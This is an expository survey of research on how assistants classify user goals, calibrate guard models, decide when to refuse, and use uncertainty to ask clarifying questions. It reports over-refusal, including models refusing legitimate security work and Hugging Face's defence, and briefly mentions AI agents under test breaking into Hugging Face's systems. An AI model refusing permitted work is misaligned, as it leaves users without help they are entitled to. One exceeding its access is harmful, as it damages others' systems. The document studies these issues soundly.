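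Larson and colleagues tried three ways of rejecting requests: a 151st label for "none of these", a threshold on the classifier's score, and a separate classifier that first decided whether a request was in scope. BERT, an early language model that they trained further on the dataset, was the most accurate model on known goals. With a threshold, it labelled 96% of in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 52% of out-of-scope ones. With the extra label, it recognised 40%, or 59% after training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100. The best system recognised 66%. Thresholds could also work much less well with less training data. Rasa, a commercial-style toolkit, recognised 31% of out-of-scope requests with a threshold, but only 1% with half as many training examples.

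Accuracy on known goals is therefore a poor guide to how often such a system does the wrong thing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, meaning their goals are not on the system's list. BERT with a threshold would accept 48 of them and mislabel at most 34 of the other 900, so most of its wrong actions would come from out-of-scope requests.

### Language models as goal classifiers

Newer models have narrowed this gap. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained RoBERTa on CLINC150 and gave Haiku the list of goals but no examples. Haiku recognised 86% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58% for RoBERTa. On known goals, RoBERTa was correct 96% of the time and Haiku 89%.

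Over the whole test, RoBERTa and Haiku were about equally accurate, at 89.1% and 88.5%, but this depends on the share of requests that are out of scope, which was 18% in the test. If each model's accuracy on in-scope and out-of-scope requests stayed the same, Haiku would be more accurate overall if the share were above 20%, while at 5% RoBERTa would get 94% right and Haiku 89%.

Haiku also rejected requests more readily. The published scores imply that it rejected about 3.5% of in-scope requests, while RoBERTa rejected about 0.2%. RoBERTa might have caught more out-of-scope requests if it had rejected requests as readily, but Rodrigues and Vas tested only one setting of each system, so the comparison does not show how many more.

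The language model's clearest advantage was in handling a new list of goals. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 goals into two halves and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored 97% on that half and 0% on the other, because it could not output a label it had not learned. Haiku scored about 94% on both. But it was roughly 400 times slower, typically taking 981 milliseconds to respond, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa.

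Smaller models do less well on real customers' messages. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 downloadable models, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026. On SNIPS, an older test with seven goals, 32 of the models scored above 80%. On messages to a fantasy cricket company, with 53 goals, the best model scored 54%. Ganesh and colleagues measured calibration on only one dataset, whose labels are short. On the other datasets, the models more often wrote something not on the list of labels, so the probability of their text was a poor guide to their confidence in a label. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect on calibration.

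A classifier built for one product can have much better scores. *Voyag* (2026) describes a voice assistant for cars that was right in 98.9% of 50,000 test decisions, with an average confidence of 94.6% and an expected calibration error of 0.053. Since it was underconfident on average, a gate using its scores would trigger slightly too many clarifying questions. These figures combine ten kinds of request. Accuracy was above 99% for nine of them but 90% for media requests, and the combined figures do not show whether the assistant was underconfident on those too.

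### Turning a list of candidates into a question

When a classifier is unsure, its scores can also suggest what to ask. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, turned the lists that conformal prediction produces into questions. Their system, CICC, works with any classifier that scores each goal. It uses labelled requests to make lists that include the right goal at a chosen average rate, such as 97%. What it does next depends on the length of the list:

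- If the list has one goal, the system acts on it.
- If the list has two to seven, a language model turns them into a question for the user.
- If the list is longer, the system asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person.

den Hengst and colleagues compared CICC with simpler rules on six public datasets and on about 20,000 Dutch requests to a bank. One rule listed only goals whose score passed a fixed threshold. Another did the same but offered the five likeliest goals when none passed. The table gives results for three of the datasets. Its percentages for lists and actions leave out the requests that CICC rejected as too ambiguous.

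| Requests (target rate) | Rule | Right goal on the list | Acts without asking | Options per question | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, in scope only (99%) | CICC | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| | Threshold, else top five | 99% | 82% | 5 | 0% |
| | Threshold only | 98% | 100% | none | 0% |
| Banking77, a public set (97%) | CICC | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| | Threshold, else top five | 97% | 84% | 5 | 0% |
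| | Threshold only | 93% | 100% | none | 0% |
| Dutch bank (90%) | CICC | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |
| | Threshold, else top five | 88% | 42% | 5 | 0% |
| | Threshold only | 70% | 100% | none | 0% |

CICC met its target on every dataset, and its questions were short. The researchers chose each target rate after trying several on the labelled requests, which weakens the formal guarantee, but they measured the results on fresh requests.

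CICC's advantage over a simple threshold varied between datasets. On CLINC150, CICC produced far fewer questions than the top-five rule. On Banking77 it produced more questions with fewer options in each, so users would have had to read about 0.8 options per request under either rule. Always offering the top five goals also met every target, but it required a question for every request.

The bank's requests were much harder than the public ones. Out of 1,000, CICC would reject 110, act at once on about 220 and ask a question about the other 670. Acting on every request would have been right only 70% of the time, so there was reason to ask, but customers might find it tiresome to be asked this often. The test involved no customers and counted a question as a success if it included the right goal. Den Hengst and colleagues left the wording of the questions and their effect on satisfaction to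 later work.

CICC's rejections identified out-of-scope requests poorly until the researchers tuned its settings. When they treated a list of more than seven goals as a sign that a CLINC150 request was out of scope, the F1 score was 0.07. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of out-of-scope requests caught, and a perfect score is 1. The score rose to 0.91 after they tuned the target rate and the maximum list length on known out-of-scope requests. List length was therefore informative, but finding the right cut-off required examples of requests the system could not handle. With the tuned settings, CICC would also have asked ordinary users more and longer questions.

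### Sending uncertain requests to a larger model

A system can pass doubtful requests to a better classifier instead of asking the user to clarify. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) combined a small, fast classifier with a large language model. The small classifier labels each request up to 20 times, with random parts of its network switched off each time. If the labels disagree, the request goes to the language model.

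They tested this on six sets of real requests, mostly from shoppers. In five, the test requests resembled the training data. In the sixth, the classifier had learned from a shopping assistant's users but had to label questions from a forum. These are the results with Claude 3 Haiku as the larger model:

| | Small classifier | Combined | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five familiar sets | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
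| F1, forum questions | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.619 |
| Seconds per request, all six sets | 0.03 | 1.29 | 2.35 |

On the familiar sets, the combination gained about two-thirds of what the language model could add, in 55% of the time. On the forum questions, it gained only a sixth. The language model would have done much better on those questions, but the small classifier often gave consistent but wrong answers, so it did not pass them on. This kind of gate depends on the weaker model's uncertainty, which was least reliable on the unfamiliar requests where the language model was most needed.

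The larger model also has to be better at the requests it receives. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) measured how far each request lay from the training examples and sent the distant ones to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model chose among the classifier's three best guesses and "none of these". On 6,492 real requests from a deployed system, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75 as they lowered the threshold until every request went to the untrained language model. After they trained it on five examples per goal, F1 stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 at every threshold. When the trained model received every request, it caught 70% of out-of-scope requests, up from 40%, but about half of the requests it flagged as out of scope were in scope.

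*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a system in which a first model passes only the goals it finds likely to a second model. This shortened the second model's list by 80% on one dataset and by half on another, but the list included the right goal only slightly more than 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the second model could not choose correctly.

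By 2026, developers could use ready-made "decision models", which return a probability for each option in a list without generating text. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, review tests of one called Jev. In one test, sending Jev's low-confidence cases to a language model was at least as accurate as using the language model for every case, and much cheaper. In another, where Jev judged answers, a similar arrangement was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge and cost a little over half as much.

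### When there is no list

These results support using thresholds where a developer can list the possible goals and collect labelled requests. CICC had about 3,600 labelled requests for calibration on CLINC150 alone. An assistant that will attempt almost anything has no such list, so it has no fixed set of goals to spread its probabilities over, and "none of these" no longer marks the limit of what it can do. It could generate a few readings of each request and choose among them, but a conformal list could then include the right reading only if the assistant had generated it. Arora and colleagues found that language models became worse at spotting out-of-scope requests when given more goals or broader ones.

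Even with a fixed list of labels, the right one can be debatable. Ganesh and colleagues used a set of voice commands in which one label covers playing music and another covers questions about music. Confusing the first with the second was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models, which suggests that the labels overlap.

The labels also leave out much of what an assistant has to infer. "Cancel a meeting" is the correct label for "cancel my three o'clock" whichever meeting the user means, and it doesn't cover authorisation. One study that Rafe and Das review found that a decision model's accuracy fell as the number of options grew, mainly in decisions about authorisation and risk. The labels don't record the user's purpose at all. The CLINC150 request "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" has the same correct label whether the account's owner or a thief sends it.

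## Experiments with classifiers that judge harmful purpose

Developers seldom learn a user's real purpose, so they train and test guard models on labels from annotators, who decide whether a request breaks a safety policy. A guard model's score therefore reflects the user's purpose only as far as the text reveals it.

Most guard models are language models that answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" and state no probability. To get one, Liu and colleagues took the raw scores $z$ that the model gives the two verdict words and rescaled them to add up to 1:

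$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{unsafe}}}{e^{z_{safe}}+e^{z_{unsafe}}}$$

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues reported the calibration of nine guard models, released in 2023 and 2024, on twelve datasets. For the six models that could judge requests, the average expected calibration error on requests ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. They treat anything above 10% as poor.

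The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on a set of plainly dangerous requests and 33.8% on a set that OpenAI compiled for content moderation. Llama-Guard's ECE was only 9.0% on the OpenAI set but 68.1% on another set of harmful requests. A developer who measured calibration on one dataset would therefore learn little about calibration on another.

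On the dataset with plotted confidence scores, most verdicts from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. If a gate triggers a question only when the guard's confidence is between 50% and 90%, it will therefore produce few questions and miss many of the guard's mistakes.

WildGuard had a different problem, underconfidence, on requests disguised to get past safety measures. Its F1 score was 92.8%, the best of the guards, but its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 score that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. More than half of the 34.9% must therefore come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A gate that sent low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have sent many that WildGuard had classified correctly.

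### Attempts to correct the scores

Temperature scaling did little to improve the calibration of the guards' scores on requests. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on a small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and Llama-Guard3's did not improve.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a blank message, measures how far its scores lean towards "safe" or "unsafe", and divides that lean out of its scores for real messages. This lowered ECE by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank message 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" for every real message by about 200. This improves calibration on datasets where every message is harmful but worsens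 it on others.

Temperature scaling worked much better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) than it did for Liu and colleagues, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of a pool of test items and measured the effect on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to another. The two studies also tested different models. Liu and colleagues' setup is closer to the situation of a developer whose users change.

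Temperature scaling does not change verdicts, so one of Hu's models, Llama-3.1-8B, still flagged 85% of harmless items afterwards. Another, OLMo-2-7B, had one of the lowest ECEs of the six, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Its confidence was also a poor predictor of its mistakes. If a human reviewed the half of the items on which OLMo was least confident, the model's error rate would fall only from 32% on all items to 25% on the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, it would fall from 17% to 8%.

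### Newer guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured newer guards in September 2026. Its seven datasets include both requests and replies, so the guards can be compared within each of the two columns below, but not across them.

| Guard model | Released | Average ECE on requests, Liu and colleagues | Average ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 2023 | 28.5% | not tested |
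| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | not tested | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 2026 | not tested | 8.8% |

The two guards from 2025 were less well calibrated than the two from 2024. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, had the lowest ECE. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then compares the two instead of predicting a verdict. Turning that comparison into a probability requires a base rate, which Lek and colleagues set at 50%.

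Some guard models react more to alarming words than to what the user wants. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them and Qwen3Guard 20%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 4. Earlier, Liu and colleagues had given Llama-Guard3 a message containing only the word "unsafe". It estimated a 53% probability that the message was safe, down from 91% for a blank message.

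The four dedicated guards that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. Which model is best depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 5% of items are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, OLMo is the best of the general models on Hu's figures, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a miss is instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B is the best of them.

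### Whether assistants respond to a stated purpose

An assistant without a separate guard may still treat users differently according to their apparent purpose. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSafeIntent* with 115 sets of matched requests. Each set has a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, at the same level of detail, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. For the locked phone, one user might say the phone is theirs, another might not say whose it is, and a third might admit to stealing it. A language model wrote the requests, another checked them, and four human annotators confirmed that nearly all the versions had the intended purpose.

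Uppaal and colleagues measured safety in two ways. Average safety is the share of all replies that are safe, and whole-set safety is the share of sets in which the replies to all three versions are safe. If a model gives 6 unsafe replies to the 30 requests in ten sets, its average safety is 80%. Its whole-set safety is also 80% if the unsafe replies all fall in two sets, but only 40% if they fall in six different sets. Among the 20 models in the study, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher whole-set safety.

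A model could score well on both measures by refusing everything, so Uppaal and colleagues also rated helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe replies a zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the mean for all models was 0.42. Ambiguous requests lowered these scores mostly because models gave unsafe answers, not because they became too cautious. When a model replied safely to both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a request, its reply to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower.

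Small changes in wording often changed the outcome. When an ambiguous request was worded five ways, the models replied safely to all five in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, they replied safely to some wordings and unsafely to others, although the purpose was equally unclear in all five. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found a related weakness in guard models, whose safety scores vary when a reply is paraphrased. Training the models to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

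The type of reply mattered a great deal for ambiguous requests:

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the original request in general terms | 22% | 58% |
| Recasts the request as a safer task and answers that in detail | 54% | 19% |
| Answers the original request directly | 22% | 52% |

Leaving out the practical steps did not make an answer safe, because a general explanation can still point to a weak spot or a useful strategy. Recasting the request worked better, but the models chose how to reply and may have recast the requests that were easiest to answer safely. The table therefore doesn't prove that recasting the others would have lowered the unsafe rate as much.

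The true unsafe rates may also be higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and in a check on one model's answers to ambiguous requests, it rated their harm 0.71 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale than human annotators did.

Uppaal and colleagues then looked for the cause of the unsafe replies. They showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked whether it should answer fully, give a limited answer or refuse. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so they had not detected the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer, though its original replies had included unsafe detail. A stricter threshold on estimated risk could help the models that missed the risk, but GPT-5.4's estimate was already high enough and its replies did not reflect it.

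### Whether refusals track the danger of the answer

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models refuse more often when their output would be closer to a usable weapon. It includes three requests about each of 430 security flaws. The first asks the model to explain the flaw, the second asks for a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw, and the third asks for an exploit, which uses the flaw to do damage such as stealing data.

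Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others are nearly working attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to become an attack. Saebo and colleagues checked the scale by giving proofs of concept to AI agents that were trying to build exploits. With a proof of concept scored 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one.

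They counted levels 1 and 2 as lower risk and levels 3 and 4 as higher risk. A well-judged gate would refuse the higher-risk requests much more often, but none of the ten models did:

| Models | Lower-risk requests refused | Higher-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% |
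| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | almost none | almost none |

Saebo and colleagues scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting 1. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. A simple rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else would score about the same, 0.733.

These results reflect the safeguards around the models more than the models themselves. For the seven models whose weights are not public, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's content filters or from a fallback to another model, which the study counts as a refusal. Each model also attempted each request only once.

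Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 of the tasks with a reason attached, such as coursework, defending the user's own software or an authorised security test. Three of the five models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 55% to between 21% and 51%, depending on the reason. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, and the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%.

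### Two users, one message

The gate can more easily handle the people in these tests who state a harmful purpose. If a thief and an owner send identical messages, a classifier given only the text must assign both the same score, so the gate must treat them alike.

Let $q$ be the share of people sending a given message who have a harmful purpose. Let $H$ be the harm from helping one of them and $B$ the benefit from helping an honest user. The gate can help everyone who sends the message, at an average loss of $qH$, or hold everyone back, at an average loss of $(1-q)B$. The lowest loss it can achieve is

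$$\min\{\,qH,\;(1-q)B\,\}$$

In the earlier example, 1,000 people have a locked phone, 10 of them are thieves, and helping a thief does 20 times as much harm as helping an owner does good. If they all type the same sentence, helping everyone does 200 units of harm and refusing everyone forgoes 990 units of benefit. Helping some of them at random would give a loss between the two, so the gate should help everyone, and no classifier that uses only the text can get the loss below 200. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score everyone 0.01, so moving the threshold past 0.01 only shifts the loss from the people whose phones were stolen to the 990 owners.

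The classifier in the earlier example could catch 9 of the 10 thieves only because most thieves worded their requests differently from most owners. Tests such as OpenSafeIntent also rely on differences in wording, since the malicious versions of their requests reveal the user's purpose. These tests show whether a model responds to a purpose the user reveals, but a user who wants to hide a harmful purpose can send the ambiguous version.

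The limit also affects defenders. Saebo and colleagues note that a request for a proof of concept can serve defence or attack. They describe an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical parts of its response, so it switched to models it could run itself.

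A gate can treat two senders of the same message differently only if it has information from outside the message, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or an identity check. Without that information, it can still change what both senders receive.

### The case for judging the answer

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer is safe instead of classifying the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues for this change using two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained on when to refuse, answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded more bluntly, although the information would have been equally useful to a bomber in both cases.

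Their method, safe completion, rewards the model during training for an answer's helpfulness $h$ multiplied by its safety $s$, each between 0 and 1:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A complete answer that breaks the safety policy gets a reward of 0, because $s$ is 0. A bare refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that explains the risks and suggests a lawful alternative might have $h=0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. The policy's criterion also changed, from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier.

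This approach helps when a user's purpose is unclear, because the assistant doesn't need to know who is asking if the answer is harmless in anyone's hands. A thief gains nothing by hiding his purpose, and an honest user who phrases a question badly still gets some help.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion by training two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained with safe completion or refusals. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, which a language model sorted into benign, ambiguous and malicious. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and for malicious requests the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse than the refusal-trained version on one group, malicious requests about illicit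 acts.

In a comparison of two released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, though it was also more capable in other ways. Its mistakes were also less serious. Among unsafe answers to 620 requests related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

Most of these figures rely on OpenAI's own policy and automatic graders. To check them, Yuan and colleagues asked outside reviewers, who were not shown the policy, to compare answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. This is the best evidence for safe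 completion, since it comes from the controlled comparison and doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety.

Answers are also easier to study than users, because a developer can generate an answer repeatedly to estimate how often it turns out unsafe, but can't rerun a user to see how often they mean harm. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) took the first few words of an answer, had the model finish it 16 times, and trained a guard to predict the share of unsafe endings. The guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 72% lower on average than that of the best alternative, although another model judged which endings were unsafe.

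### What a rule about answers still has to assume

Judging replies instead of requests doesn't reliably improve calibration. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-Guard's average expected calibration error was 22.7% for replies, lower than for requests, but WildGuard's was 18.8%, higher than for requests. Some guards' verdicts on a reply also depend on the request. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe replies with unsafe requests instead of safe ones, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging replies.

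Experts also struggle to rate how dangerous an output is. In CyberDualEval, pairs of experts gave a proof of concept the same score only 53% of the time, though they agreed 82% of the time on whether it was lower or higher risk.

Deciding which answers are safe also requires an assumption about who will receive them. Yuan and colleagues graded harm by combining how severe it could be with how likely it is, and that likelihood depends on the base rate of harmful purpose. Under a rule about answers, the developer estimates this rate once for each type of content, instead of the assistant estimating it for each user.

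Under OpenAI's policy, if a user clearly says that they want to hurt someone, the model should also refuse to give them even general information that it would give to anyone else. Other developers may want a stricter policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

Safe completion works best when the danger comes from specific details. A student can learn how a virus spreads without a laboratory protocol, and most people lose little when the answer omits it. A vaccine researcher who needs the protocol loses more by getting the same limited answer as everyone else.

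The locked phone is a harder case because instructions that are harmless when the owner asks for them become harmful when a thief does. Yuan and colleagues list a similar request, for ways to regain access to an account, as ambiguous. For such requests, the assistant must either estimate the user's purpose or apply one policy to everyone.

Recasting the request can help in some of these cases. For example, an assistant could explain how to unlock the phone through its manufacturer, which can ask for proof of purchase that most thieves lack.

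## Experiments with language models' own signals of uncertainty

An assistant that accepts almost any request has no list of goals to choose from, but its language model also produces signals of uncertainty. Researchers have mostly used these signals to catch wrong answers to factual questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 ways of scoring uncertainty from the probabilities of the model's words, its stated confidence, disagreement among several of its answers, or its internal activity.

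Suppose a user asks, "When does the library open tomorrow?" and the assistant is about to answer "9 am". The cheapest score uses the probabilities the model calculated while writing. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or piece of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over the $L$ tokens of the answer keeps long answers from scoring worse just for being long:

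$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{request and earlier tokens})$$

The probability a model assigns to its answer can serve as a confidence score without any extra text, though some providers do not reveal these probabilities. The score also measures confidence in a wording rather than a meaning. If the model gives "9 am" a probability of 0.4, "nine o'clock" 0.4 and "10 am" 0.2, the first two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.8, but the score for "9 am" is only 0.4.

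A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. This takes one short extra request and works with any model. But the rating is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

Sampling several answers gets around differences in wording. For *semantic entropy*, the model answers the same question perhaps ten times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy in bits is

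$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit. This measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning, and it requires generating ten answers and comparing them. The entropy is also 0 when the model repeats the same mistake ten times. The developer can instead sample interpretations of the request by having the model rewrite the question in several ways, each more specific than the original, and answer each version.

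A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. It adds almost no computing time, but the developer needs labelled examples to train it and access to the model's internals. The labels determine what the probe measures, and could record whether an answer was right or whether a question was ambiguous.

### One question, three readings

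If the assistant is unsure what the user meant, it should usually ask. If it understands the question but does not know the answer, asking the user will not help, so it should look the answer up or abstain. Most of these signals do not distinguish between the two situations.

Suppose the town's library has three branches, Central, North and South, and the user is equally likely to mean any of them. Let $R$ be the reading, meaning the branch, and $Y$ the model's answer. The total entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

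$$H(Y)=I(Y;R)+H(Y\mid R)$$

The first part is how much the answer depends on the reading, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. The table gives both in bits for four possible models.

| Model's answers for Central, North and South | Total | From the reading | From the answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | Ask which branch |
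| A guess among 8, 9 and 10 for each branch | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | Look it up or abstain |
| 8, 9, and a guess between 8 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Ask, then abstain if the user means South |
| 9 for every branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |

Semantic entropy is 1.58 for both of the first two models, so a gate based on it would treat them alike, even though asking a question would resolve all of the first model's uncertainty and none of the second's. There is no reason for the last model to ask, as with the duplicate calendar entries.

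*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced ICE, a method for estimating how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question and how much from missing knowledge. The model generates several clarified versions of a question and answers each. Disagreement between the answers to different versions indicates ambiguity, and variation among the answers to a single version indicates missing knowledge.

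*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) measured how well common signals detect ambiguity. One test used AmbigQA, a set of real questions that people marked as ambiguous or not. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and answer probability, had AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the model's activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the probes did not have this advantage and no signal exceeded 0.57, although a language model had supplied the ambiguity labels there.

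Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that scores based on disagreement between answers or between models are guaranteed to track the model's lack of knowledge only if the question is unambiguous.

Correcting for ambiguity helps predict errors. When Qwen3-14B answered TriviaQA questions, adding an estimate of ambiguity to semantic entropy raised the score for ranking likely errors from 0.64 to 0.76, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. One question was how many levels Pac-Man has, and valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted error rate for this question was 73.8% with semantic entropy alone and 0.0% with the correction.

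However, this test counted an answer as correct if it fitted any valid reading. "256" would be the wrong answer for a user who wanted to know when the game stops getting harder. A gate should therefore treat the ambiguity estimate as a separate reason to ask for clarification, since using it only to lower the predicted error would make the assistant answer more of the ambiguous questions without asking.

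### Testing whether the answer changes with the reading

In *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues proposed judging ambiguity separately for each model and counting two readings with the same answer as one. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous for a model that can give both answers, but not for a model that knows only the later film.

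Their method, CircleClar, works in three steps:

1. The model lists every answer that could be right, six times over.
2. For each answer on the combined list, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer.
3. It answers each clarified question ten times. The answer stays on the list if it comes up most often and at least 60% of the time.

The assistant abstains if no answers remain, gives the answer if one remains, and asks the user if two or more remain. A question with three candidate answers takes 39 requests to the model, plus the comparisons between answers.

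To find out which answers each model could give, Tang and colleagues took clarified questions from the dataset and checked whether the model answered them consistently. They compared these reference answers with the lists produced by CircleClar, by ICE, by sampling 50 answers and by asking the model once for all the answers. The table gives each method's F1 scores on 100 questions whose annotations they had corrected by hand.

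| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| ICE | 63.9% | 77.9% |
| One request for a list | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| 50 sampled answers | 55.5% | 61.8% |

CircleClar had the best F1 in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, including some with requests to write database queries. With GPT-5.5, however, its extra steps gained almost nothing over a single request for a list. ICE did better with that model because it found 85% of the reference answers, compared with 68% for CircleClar. ICE also had an advantage because Tang and colleagues tuned its cut-off for each model and dataset but kept CircleClar's at 60%. On the other hand, they built the reference answers with a consistency check much like CircleClar's.

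CircleClar was also the best method overall at detecting which questions were ambiguous for a given model. Most of the rival scores did little better than chance, though they had done well in earlier work that tested whether a question was ambiguous for anyone. Putting the decision rule in the prompt and letting the model choose between answering, asking and abstaining brought little consistent improvement over a generic instruction.

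A gate that judges ambiguity by what the model knows can miss readings the model doesn't know. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, even if the user had just watched the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues note that their definition also leaves out readings that a model can recognise but cannot answer. CircleClar also doesn't estimate how likely each reading is. A list of two answers leads to a question whether the user is equally likely to mean either or 99% likely to mean the first, so a gate lacks the probabilities it needs to weigh the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake.

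Tang and colleagues describe two earlier systems that were also built to decide when to ask for clarification. CLAM, by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), had a model classify each question as ambiguous or not and asked the user only about the ambiguous ones. Zhang and Choi's Intent-Sim, one of the rival scores in the 2026 test, simulated what different users might mean and calculated the entropy over those intentions. Tang and colleagues also cite Su and Cardie (2026), who found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked directly but answer it anyway in ordinary use.

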